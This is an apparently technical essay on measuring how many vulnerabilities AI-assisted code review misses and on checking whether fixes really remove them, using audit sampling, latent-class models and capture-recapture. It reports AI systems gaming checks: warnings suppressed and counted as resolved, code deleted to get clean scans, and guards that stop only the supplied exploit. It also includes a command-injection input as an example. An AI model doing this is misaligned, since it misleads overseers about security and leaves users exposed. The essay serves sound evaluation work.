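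The low-risk stratum needs sampling too, because the one real alert found there counts as 32 in the estimate. A team that skipped this stratum would in effect have assumed that it contained no real alerts.

Stratification can also make sampling unflagged code more practical if the vulnerabilities are concentrated. If 40 of the 50 missed vulnerabilities were in 5,000 functions that handle outside input, a sample of 1,500 of those functions should contain about 12. Checking the sample would still take 750 hours and would provide no information about the other 95,000 functions.

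### Auditors who make mistakes

So far the auditors have always been right. When real alerts are rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, show how to adjust for errors if someone knows how often they happen:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

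If auditors recognise 80% of the real alerts but also label 2% of the harmless ones real, the observed 3% becomes 1% / 78%, or 1.3%. The filter then dismissed about 103 real alerts, not 240, and its retention is 85%. If the auditors miss 20% of the real alerts but never raise a false alarm, the true share is 3.75%, or 300 alerts, and retention is 67%. (Both figures leave the 600 kept alerts unchanged.)

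A second person could quickly re-examine the 12 alerts labelled real, but that check alone can only lower the count of real alerts, which favours the filter. They also need to check some of the other 388.

Experts often disagree about whether code is vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the labels that Croft's and Risse's teams had given the same 70 BigVul functions. The teams agreed on 77% of them, but they would have agreed on 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore only 0.55.

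Raw agreement is even less informative when nearly all the dismissed flags are harmless. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), two people judged whether 386 pairs of code fragments did the same thing. They agreed on 90% of the pairs, mostly because both rejected 329 of them. At least one person accepted each of the other 57 pairs, but both accepted only 19. An audit of dismissals has the same imbalance, so its report should give these counts as well as the percentage.

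Some disagreements come from different definitions of a vulnerability. Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to check labels by running the code, and it disagreed with Risse's team on 21 of 92 functions. In 17 of those cases, the agent had confirmed a flaw in a function that the team called secure. In seven of those 17, the team had attributed the reported CVE to a different function in the same commit, while the agent accepted any real flaw in the labelled function. Auditors can avoid this kind of disagreement by agreeing in advance on what counts as a vulnerability.

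Difficult cases also tend to disappear from the data. Du and colleagues discarded alerts whose status remained uncertain. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) had two people label each warning and a third settle conflicts, then dropped the warnings they still couldn't agree on. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the alerts on which a filter is most likely to fail. If 8 of the 400 audited dismissals stayed unresolved, it would be more honest to report both the 71% retention from counting them as false and the 60% from counting them as real. The unresolved share can be large; Zhang and Chen's agent left 22% of 35,849 labelled functions undecided.

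### Hiding the filter's verdict

Auditors who know that the filter dismissed an alert may check it less carefully. *Trusting the Tool* tested this kind of deference in AI auditors by giving functions from PrimeVul to eleven model configurations, along with notes from an analyser, some of them deliberately false. A false note that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably prevent this. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A filter's dismissal is also an assurance that code is safe, so an AI auditor that sees it will probably miss more of the filter's mistakes.

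The simplest protection is to mix kept and dismissed alerts and remove the filter's verdicts and explanations before anyone labels them. Zhang and Chen did something similar when they had two people check 581 of their agent's decisions. The reviewers agreed on their own decision before seeing the agent's, and they supported at least 90% of the agent's decisions in every group. But both reviewers were co-authors, and they worked from test inputs and logs the agent had produced, so they could have missed a flaw that the agent's tests never triggered.

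Mixing the alerts also helps auditors apply the same standard to both kinds. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result were due to get an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result got a phone call a week or so later. Some patients with a negative result had X-rays anyway, and a correction based on them lowered the test's estimated reliability in ruling out fractures below the 97% the researchers wanted. A team that tries to exploit every kept flag but only skims the dismissed ones would make the same mistake.

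### Estimating the auditors' errors without an answer key

Rogan and Gladen's adjustment needs the auditors' error rates, which a team usually doesn't know. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a way to estimate them without a perfect reference. It uses a latent-class model, which treats the true status of each case as unobserved.

It needs two tests and two groups with different shares of real cases. Each group produces a table of four counts: both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. Once the group's size is known, three of the four counts are free to vary, so two groups provide six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: a miss rate and a false positive rate for each test, and the share of real cases in each group. For example, the chance that both tests are positive is

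θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

where θ is the share of real cases, β₁ and β₂ are the miss rates, and α₁ and α₂ are the false positive rates. Hui and Walter solve the resulting equations together. There are two mirror-image solutions, so the user has to assume that the tests are better than guessing.

They tried the model on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The researchers who provided the sanatorium data had estimated these rates directly, from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by growing the bacteria, and got 3.0% and 3.3%.

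For an alert filter, two auditors could serve as the tests, and the kept and dismissed alerts as the groups. But the method assumes each auditor's error rates are the same in both groups. That is doubtful here, because the real vulnerabilities a filter dismisses are probably harder to recognise than those it keeps.

It also assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent, so that when one misses a real alert, the other is no more likely to miss it. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two people reading the same code work in more similar ways, and so do two language models. A person who reads the code and a program that tries to trigger the flaw would be a better pair.

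*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated about half a million datasets with four tests, two of which violated this assumption by tending to miss the same cases. The model typically overstated the recall of those two tests by about 9 percentage points and underestimated how common the disease was. In an audit, the same errors would undercount the real vulnerabilities among the dismissals and overstate retention. The usual statistical checks identified the correct pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and pointed to an unrelated pair in about half of the datasets or more.

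The tests must also be designed to detect the same thing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three security scanners on the same items and found almost no agreement beyond chance, with a kappa below 0.09 for every pair. Of the items flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. The disagreements corresponded to the kinds of attack each scanner was suited to detect, so a model that assumed a single hidden truth would treat those differences as errors.

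### Planting known flaws in live review

Another approach is to add flaws to real code changes and count how many the reviewer finds. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for ordinary software errors in the early 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives the estimator:

total errors ≈ s × t / c

Here t is the number of planted errors, s is the number of errors a tester finds, both planted and natural, and c is the number of those that were planted. If the tester finds 25 errors, including 6 of 20 planted ones, the estimated total is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves 63 natural ones. The reasoning is that the tester found 30% of the planted errors, so the 19 natural errors found are probably also 30% of all the natural ones.

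With so few planted errors, finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. If 5 of the 25 errors the tester found had been planted, the estimate would have been 80 natural errors, and with 4 it would have been 105. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for the method.

Planting more flaws would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for a difference in how hard planted and natural flaws are to find. In NIST's Wireshark exercise, analysers found an average of 29% of the planted flaws and 9% of the natural ones. If a reviewer with those rates found 9 natural flaws, the formula would estimate a total of 31, but the true number would be about 100. The Air Force report suggests sorting flaws by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each category. This helps only if some planted flaws are as hard to find as the hardest natural ones, and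 nobody knows how hard the undiscovered ones are to find.

A large advantage of planting flaws over sampling is that the team decides how many there are. With 100 planted flaws, it can measure recall on them to within about 10 percentage points, even if natural vulnerabilities are extremely rare. It can also trace each planted flaw to see whether the harness skipped the file, the model missed the flaw, the filter dismissed the finding or a programmer ignored it.

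Planted vulnerabilities could reach users, so someone outside the review has to keep a list of them and block each affected change until the flaw is gone. The reviewer and the programmers must not be able to see the list, or the test will measure how well they perform when they know what to look for.

Teams can use the same idea to test their auditors. If they secretly add 20 known real alerts to the 400 dismissals and the auditors recognise 16, the auditors' recall is roughly 80%. Recall is one of the two accuracy rates in Rogan and Gladen's formula. This estimate is likely to be too high if the known alerts are easier to recognise than the real ones among the dismissals.

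### Costs and claims

The hours below come from the examples above and cover only the labelling.

| Method | Work | What the team can estimate | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of dismissals | 400 alerts, 100 hours | Real alerts that the filter dismissed | Too few real alerts in the sample |
| Stratified audit | 400 alerts, 100 hours | The same, about as precisely as with 670 random alerts | Too little checking of "safe" strata |
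| Random sample of unflagged code | 24,000 functions, 12,000 hours | Vulnerabilities that nobody flagged | A clean sample that looks like perfect recall |
| Two auditors and a latent-class model | Double the labelling | The auditors' error rates and the true share of real alerts | Shared mistakes that make the filter look better |
| Planted flaws | 100 flaws to write, track and remove | Recall on flaws of that kind | Planted flaws that are easier than natural ones |

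For an alert filter, the stratified audit usually reveals the most for the effort, because the dismissed alerts are already listed and enough of them are real for a sample to include some. But it covers only what the analyser flagged.

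## Estimating what nobody found from the overlap between reviewers

To estimate how many vulnerabilities no tool has flagged, a team can have two reviewers search the same code separately and compare their lists. The reviewers may have found most of the vulnerabilities if their lists are nearly identical, but there are probably many more to find if the lists barely overlap. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

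### The two-list estimate

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 vulnerabilities, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. B found half of A's 40, which suggests B's recall is 50%. B's 30 would then be half of all the vulnerabilities in the code, making the total 60, and 10 would remain that neither reviewer found.

In general, if A finds n₁ vulnerabilities, B finds n₂, and both find m, the estimated total is

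N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. It is also Mills's formula for planted errors, with A's findings in place of the planted ones, so nobody has to write any flaws and the "marked" flaws are natural.

Like Mills's formula, the estimate is unstable when few findings match. If the reviewers find 6 and 5 vulnerabilities with 2 in common, the estimated total is 15. With 1 in common it is 30, and with none the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction for small counts is

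N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

which gives 13, 20 and 41 in the same three cases.

Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection in 1992, in *Estimating software fault content before coding*. In an inspection, several people read the same document and list its faults, so the lists the method needs already exist. Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of this research in 2004. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites both for the point that the method fails when the lists depend on one another.

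The formula makes four assumptions, and the error can go in either direction:

| Assumption | How it fails | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers are independent | They miss the same flaws | Too low |
| | They specialise in different flaws | Too high |
| All flaws are equally easy to find | The hard ones escape both reviewers | Too low |
| The team matches findings correctly | It counts one flaw as two | Too high |
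| | It treats two different flaws as one | Too low |
| Every finding is real | One reviewer adds false alarms | Too high |

The estimate can be far too high when reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, split equally between two kinds. One reviewer finds 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the other reviewer does the reverse. Each finds 45 flaws, but only 8 are on both lists, so the estimate is 45 × 45 / 8, or about 253.

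### A test with a known total

SecPRBench can be used to check this method because it has one known flaw in each of 265 code changes. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws, GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and both found 144. The estimated total is 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208. The two models found 206 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about two flaws, but they missed 59. Chapman's version gives the same estimate, and the usual 95% interval ends at about 211, well below 265, so chance doesn't explain the error.

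The formula goes wrong because it takes the share of GPT-5.6 sol's flaws that GPT-6 sol also found, 97%, as GPT-6 sol's recall on all flaws. GPT-6 sol found only 50% of the 117 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed. False alarms and bad matching don't explain the error either, since a judge had checked every finding against the known flaw.

Yang and colleagues' published results allow three more comparisons. Two are between different harnesses for the same model. The third treats three models from different companies as a single reviewer and compares it with a model from a fourth company.

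| Lists compared | Flaws on each list | On both | Found in total | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 206 | 208 | 265 |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex CLI and in Codex Security | 148 and 126 | 117 | 157 | 159 | 265 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in Defending Code | 192 and 212 | 181 | 223 | 225 | 260 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together, and Opus 5.5 | 238 and 196 | 193 | 241 | 242 | 265 |

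In each case the formula estimates that reviewers missed only one or two flaws, when they actually missed between 24 and 108. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. If Grok, GPT-6 sol and GLM made mistakes independently, all three would have missed the same flaw in about 3.5 of the 265 changes, but they did so in 27.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that if their eight agents made errors independently, all eight would be expected to miss fewer than one of the same flaws. They actually all missed 23. The paper offers four possible reasons: the flaws may be especially hard to find, the reference descriptions may be hard to satisfy, the judge may have made the same mistake about several agents, or the models may share training data. The results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

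Differences in difficulty could produce an error of this size without any shared training. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which any reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which any reviewer finds 10% of the time. Two reviewers working independently will each find about 50 flaws, and about 41 of these, nearly all easy, will be the same. The overlap then gives an estimate of 61 flaws when there are actually 100. Estimating the two groups separately would correctly give 50 for each, but a team can't sort undiscovered flaws by difficulty, as with planted flaws.

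The count bias that Gupta and colleagues measured could have a similar effect, since two models may both miss the most flaws in the files that have the most.

### Three models and 121 findings

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison in which different models' findings overlapped very little. Echo sells a product that runs several models on the same code, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model isn't enough. The counts come from its press release on IT Business Net, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026).

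Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, using the same harness for each model. The models raised 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 121 distinct issues remained after Echo removed duplicates, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false positives. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and 1 by all three.

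Anne Chao's estimator, from 1987, uses such counts to estimate how many issues no model found. Suppose that each of three models has the same chance p of finding any given issue. The expected numbers of issues found by none, one and two of the models are then:

- none: N(1 − p)³
- one: f₁ = 3Np(1 − p)²
- two: f₂ = 3Np²(1 − p)

Squaring f₁ and dividing by 3f₂ gives exactly the number of issues that no model found. For Echo's data this is 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167, so the estimated total is 121 + 167 = 288. A simpler version of the estimator, f₁² / 2f₂, suits cases with many more than three searches. Here it gives 250 missed issues and a total of 371, which is too high for three models even if all the assumptions hold.

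The counts fit the three-model version well. They imply that each model finds about one issue in six and that all three should agree on 1.3 issues, close to the one observed. But the good fit doesn't confirm the estimate, because false alarms that differ from model to model would produce the same pattern.

Echo's own tests suggest that some of the 121 issues weren't real. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie, reports that the models rated 55 issues High or Critical and that Echo tried to exploit all of them. Of these, 31 were High severity, 11 worked but did less damage than claimed, and 13 didn't work. At the same rate, about 29 of the 121 issues would be false. Removing them lowers the estimate to about 220 if shared and unshared findings were equally likely to be false, and to about 176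 if each false issue came from only one model.

The true share of false findings could be higher or lower. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits, and a failed exploit doesn't prove the code is safe. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures that Echo compiled for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of its 23,019 candidates and confirmed 91% of those. Even if only 9% of Echo's 121 issues were false, each reported by only one model, the estimate would fall from 288 to about 242.

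Matching errors matter as much. If 10 of the 100 unshared issues were really 5 flaws that two models had described differently, the estimated total would be 224.

It can also be unclear whether a model "found" an issue. For one flaw in the npm package, GLM-5.3 reported a Critical vulnerability and Mythos a High one, while GPT-5.6 Sol said the behaviour was documented. Echo rated the flaw Low based on its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed the behaviour, but a strict count would record its response as a miss.

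Uneven difficulty makes the estimate too low, whereas false alarms make it too high. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, adding a third reviewer would raise Chao's estimate only to 68. When difficulty varies but the reviewers are otherwise independent and every finding is real, Chao's estimate is on average a lower bound. Echo's data don't meet those conditions, so the figure of 288 is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

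There are at least two possible reasons why Echo's models agreed so much less than those on SecPRBench. First, a SecPRBench agent starts from a change that contains a flaw, while Echo's models searched whole projects and could look in different places. Smith describes a flaw that lets a 512-byte input crash a service that uses the npm package. Mythos reported it, GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that code while looking for a different kind of attack. Second, Echo ran each model only once per project, so some of the disagreement could be random variation between runs.

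### Running the same model again

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), who all work for Snyk, measured this variation in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the reports with a reference list of 44 flaws.

When a model found a flaw on the list, it usually found it every time: 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. Findings that weren't on the list were much less stable:

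| Runs in which the finding appeared | Findings not on the reference list |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

(These figures count a finding once for each configuration that reported it.)

Chao's estimator for five runs multiplies f₁² / 2f₂ by 4/5. Here it gives about 107 unseen findings on top of the 161 seen. But this estimates how many different claims the models would make if someone kept running them, and many of those claims may be false.

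The stable findings cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is too low. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting found the same 25 listed flaws in all five runs. Comparing any two runs gives an estimated total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which would mean that the model found everything, but the list has 44 flaws. (The study reports 68% recall for this configuration rather than 25 / 44 = 57%, probably because it averages over projects.) Repeating a run reveals flaws that a model misses by chance, but not those that it misses every time. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, similarly says that a single model tends to view code "through the exact same lens".

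Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the reference list is circular. Snyk's own analyser produced it, so that analyser scores 100% by definition, and a finding that isn't on the list may be right or wrong. In one project, the models reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs, but the function they flagged only prints the query and returns an empty list. In another, they also reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs, but there the code pastes an identifier straight into a real database command. Tal and colleagues think their analyser probably missed a genuine flaw in that case. Snyk (2026) plans to use an independent reference in a later version.

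Theodoro describes a system that applies capture-recapture (the general name for these methods) to AI security audits. VSAT, presented in a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima, has a language model audit a web application through several "lenses" and uses the overlap between their findings to estimate how complete the audit is. If the lenses direct the model towards different kinds of flaw, their findings will overlap less and the estimated total number of flaws will be too high. If the model misses the same flaws through every lens, the estimated total will be too low. It would be hard to tell which error is larger without testing on a program whose flaws are all known.

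A project by Parit Kansal (2026) applied the method to language models that look for labelling errors in data, and ran into a different problem. According to Theodoro, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than counting the errors found.

### Agreement on a flaw that does not exist

Overlap methods also depend on someone checking the findings that reviewers share, since AI agents, like static analysers, can agree on a false alarm.

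In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used more than 80 AI agents to search OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message step by step by sending altered versions and learning from the program's responses whether the padding is valid. The paper's introduction says that more than 80 agents endorsed the finding, but the detailed account describes ten agents assigned to review it, all of which confirmed it.

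Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The two cases that used a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing. All the agents had assumed that valid padding always gives the program the real key. It does for the original message, but an altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key. The next integrity check then fails, just as it does when the padding is invalid.

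A false alarm raises the estimate of unfound flaws if only one reviewer reports it, but lowers the estimate if both do. In the example where A found 40 flaws, B found 30 and both found 20, the formula estimated 10 unfound flaws. If A alone had also reported 10 false ones, the estimate would rise to 15. If both had reported the same 10 false ones, it would fall to about 7, and the review would look more complete because the reviewers had made the same mistakes.

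Reviewers can also be wrong when they agree that code is safe. In lcms2, a colour management library, Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a suspected integer overflow because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file. An agent with different instructions later found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw received a CVE.

These are individual cases from one person's project, but they fit a broader result that Agarwal cites. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models are more capable. In Echo's study, only one of the eight findings that all three models initially agreed on survived the filtering.

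### Allowing for dependence

Theodoro studied a similar problem, counting the actions of an AI agent that none of its logs recorded. In live tests, the true number was known and failures in the logging system caused the losses. Two of the logs passed through components that failed at the same time. The 95% interval based on these two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. Comparing them with a record of the changes left behind at the end, which missed actions for different reasons, raised this to 269 of 277. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300.)

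As with pairs of auditors, this is a reason to combine reviewers that work in different ways, such as an AI reviewer and a fuzzer. However, they may then specialise in different kinds of vulnerability, which would reduce their overlap and push the estimate up.

The width of an interval doesn't reveal this kind of error. In Theodoro's simulations, raising losses by a fifth for actions that the final record couldn't show cut the share of intervals containing the true value from about 95% to 19%, but made the intervals only slightly wider.

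With three reviewers, a statistical model can allow for dependence between pairs. It still has to assume that no further dependence connects all three, and the data can't test this assumption. A team also needs to know which reviewers found each flaw, but Echo's press release gives only the totals.

A simpler approach is to see how the answer changes with the assumed dependence. The odds ratio compares B's odds of finding a flaw that A found with its odds of finding one that A missed. It equals 1 if the reviewers are independent. For any odds ratio,

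flaws nobody found = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the first example, A alone found 20 flaws, B alone found 10, and both found another 20. The estimated number of unfound flaws is 10 if the two reviewers' detections are independent, and 50 if the odds ratio between them is 5.

Of the 148 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found on SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol found 144 and missed 4, odds of 36 to 1. Of the 117 that GPT-5.6 sol missed, GPT-6 sol found 58 and missed 59, odds of about 1 to 1. The odds ratio is about 37, and it ranges from about 20 to 45 in the other three comparisons. The example with equal numbers of easy and hard flaws has an odds ratio of about 21, even though its reviewers share no habits.

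A team can measure the odds ratio for its own reviewers by running both reviewers on old code with known vulnerabilities and counting the ones neither finds. The result may not carry over to new code, where the undiscovered flaws could be harder to find or of different kinds. The range of plausible estimates can also be very wide. If the odds ratio in the first example were 20, the 50 flaws found would be a fifth of an estimated 250.

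## Whether a fix removes the vulnerability or only the warning

Once a reviewer has found a vulnerability, someone still has to remove it, and the flag can disappear without that happening. Take a Python function behind a web page that checks whether a machine is online:

```python
def ping(host):
    return os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)
```

The function pastes the visitor's text into a shell command, so a visitor who enters "example.com; rm -r data" also deletes a directory on the server. A scanner flags the second line. That flag can go away in five ways:

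| What happened | Second line afterwards | Attack works | Ping works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | `return subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", "--", host]).returncode` | No | Yes |
| Deletion | `return None` | No | No |
| Rewriting | `return getattr(os, "system")("ping -c 1 " + host)` | Yes | Yes |
| Suppression | `return os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)  # nosemgrep` | Yes | Yes |
| Closing the alert | Unchanged | Yes | Yes |

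The repair passes the text to ping as a single argument, so no shell interprets the semicolon. The rewritten line does the same thing as the original, but a rule that looks for direct calls to os.system no longer matches it. Deleting the feature can be right if nobody needs it. All five changes lower the number of open flags by one.

Re-running the scanner doesn't distinguish these versions. Replaying the attack exposes the last three, and a functional test that pings a known machine exposes the deletion. A sixth version, which only strips semicolons from the input, passes both tests because the original attack fails and ping still works. But the input "example.com && rm -r data" still runs the injected command. Someone has to try variants of the attack to find this flaw.

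### CodeCureAgent and the word "resolved"

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an AI agent that clears warnings from the analyser SonarQube. The agent first decides whether a warning is correct. If so, it edits the code, and if not, it adds a comment that silences the warning. The system then builds the project, checks that SonarQube no longer raises the warning and raises no new ones, and runs the project's tests. A change that passes all three checks counts as a "plausible fix".

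By this count, the agent fixed 968 of 1,000 warnings. The total combines two different outcomes:

| | Judged correct, so repaired | Judged false, so suppressed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 696 | 304 | 1,000 |
| Plausible fixes | 665 | 303 | 968 |
| Warnings checked by hand | 191 | 100 | 291 |
| Agent's verdict was right | 186 | 81 | 267 |
| Correct repair or suppression | 170 | 81 | 251 |

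A suppression passes the three checks almost automatically, because a comment can't break the build or the tests, and it silences the analyser. The checks therefore couldn't catch the 19 suppressions that hid a correct warning. Joos and colleagues note that such mistakes at least leave the program's behaviour unchanged. That is reassuring for a style rule, but if the warning is about a vulnerability, the vulnerability remains. The agent also tends to use a comment that silences every SonarQube rule on its line, including rules that might flag something there later.

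The data provide little evidence about security, since only 1.2% of the 1,000 warnings were classed as vulnerabilities. The hand-checked set also has one warning per rule, so its 19% error rate isn't an estimate for a typical project. Joos and colleagues publish the split between repairs and suppressions, which a dashboard showing only "968 resolved" would omit.

### Code that pleases the scanner

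Rescanning the code is a weak test of a fix, even when nobody has suppressed a warning. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains AI attackers and defenders against each other, compared an analyser's results with those of real exploits on 600 code changes. The analyser marked 175 of the changes as clean, but 19 of those (11%) were exploitable.

The test gets weaker still when a system works towards a clean scan. PromSec, a method for making language models write safer code, scans a model's output, repairs what the scanner flags, turns the result into a better prompt and tries again until the scanner finds nothing or the attempts run out. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*), tested PromSec and three similar methods. Earlier evaluations had usually measured security on one set of tasks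 and function on another. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same code, with three scanners. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,140 Python tasks:

| Share of outputs | Model alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No flags from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No flags from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| No flags from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Pass all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Pass all tests with no flags from any scanner | 32.2% | 24.5% |

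PromSec reduced flags, but it also reduced the share of code that both worked and had no flags. With another model, DeepSeek-Coder, it turned 63 working but flagged programs into unflagged programs that no longer worked. In 92% of those cases, it had simply removed the vulnerable code. A different method, CodeGuard+, once returned only import lines and an empty function, which left scanners nothing to flag.

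CodeQL's near-perfect scores also reflect what CodeQL fails to detect more than how secure the code is. Dai and colleagues inspected a sample of outputs from one setup by hand and published verdicts for 42 of them. They judged 21 to be vulnerable, and CodeQL had missed 19 of those. Some of the labels are debatable, though. One supposed miss elsewhere in the paper is a program that runs a shell script supplied by the user, which is what the task required.

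A follow-up, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), reports that analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs don't work. The first figure needs some care because a program counts as secure only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o's review and the functional tests, so broken code and GPT-4o's false alarms both lower the security score. When Dai and colleagues used two other language models as judges, one flagged all 42 programs in the hand-checked sample. But the finding about broken code doesn't depend on a language-model judge, and it agrees with the earlier study.

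Both studies tested methods built for older models, but scanning has since become more closely integrated with code generation. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) proposes running an analyser after every line the model writes and rolling back any line it flags. The final scan is then almost certain to be clean, so it is weak evidence that the code is secure, and security has to be tested another way.

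### Replaying the exploit

An exploit that worked before a change and fails afterwards is much better evidence of a fix than a missing flag, because suppressing the warning or disguising the flagged pattern can't stop the exploit from working. But an exploit tests only one route to the flaw, and an AI agent that has the exploit can block that route and leave the others open.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch for a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler translates the Ruby code, and a virtual machine runs the result. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. Because of an off-by-one error, it sometimes didn't do this for exactly 15 arguments, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the compiler,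 whereas the agent added a check where the virtual machine crashed. The check stopped the supplied exploit, but other routines that read arguments could still crash in the same way. If the first argument happened to be a real array, the check let it through and the program silently used the wrong arguments.

To find such patches, Shen and colleagues ran fuzzers to produce further inputs that triggered each flaw, along with harmless inputs that shouldn't. They then compared the patched program's output on the harmless inputs with that of a carefully checked repair, and ran the project's own tests. They gave 213 flaws in C and C++ programs to eleven agents, including these:

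| Agent | Stops the supplied exploit | Also stops the variants | Also preserves correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

Exploit replay alone would rank GPT-5 far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini solved slightly more tasks. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed a later check, 41 were local guards like the one in mruby. Another agent's failed patch, for the network traffic analyser nDPI, avoided a memory overflow by deleting the whole block that read details of encrypted connections.

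Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so 59% is probably too low for ordinary vulnerabilities. A manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place.

### Functional tests and expert review

A project's existing tests can miss a repair that breaks something, because they often don't cover the code around the flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. The PHP function range() crashed on the call range(9.9, []). One possible repair rejects any argument of the wrong type. It stops the crash and passes all the old tests, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text to a number. The developers' own repair came with a new test for that call.

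Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs whose official repairs had included new tests from the developers. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the old tests in 94.6%, but only 60.7% passed when the developers' new tests were included. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed this stricter test. Some of those failures may be legitimate repairs that made a different design choice. A patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. In one case, the agent correctly repaired a web framework and updated a test file. The evaluation software then couldn't add the developers' test to that file and scored the repair as a failure. Le and colleagues changed their software to prevent this.

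Expert reviewers can look for problems that no test covers, such as another route to the same flaw or a new flaw introduced by the patch, but this work is slow. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by a team that builds automated repair systems, has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check and are still wrong. Sorting patches into it took so much manual effort that the team ran each agent setup only once. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the disagreements over vulnerability labels show, so their approval doesn't prove that a patch is correct either.

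### The 1Password and Trail of Bits dispute

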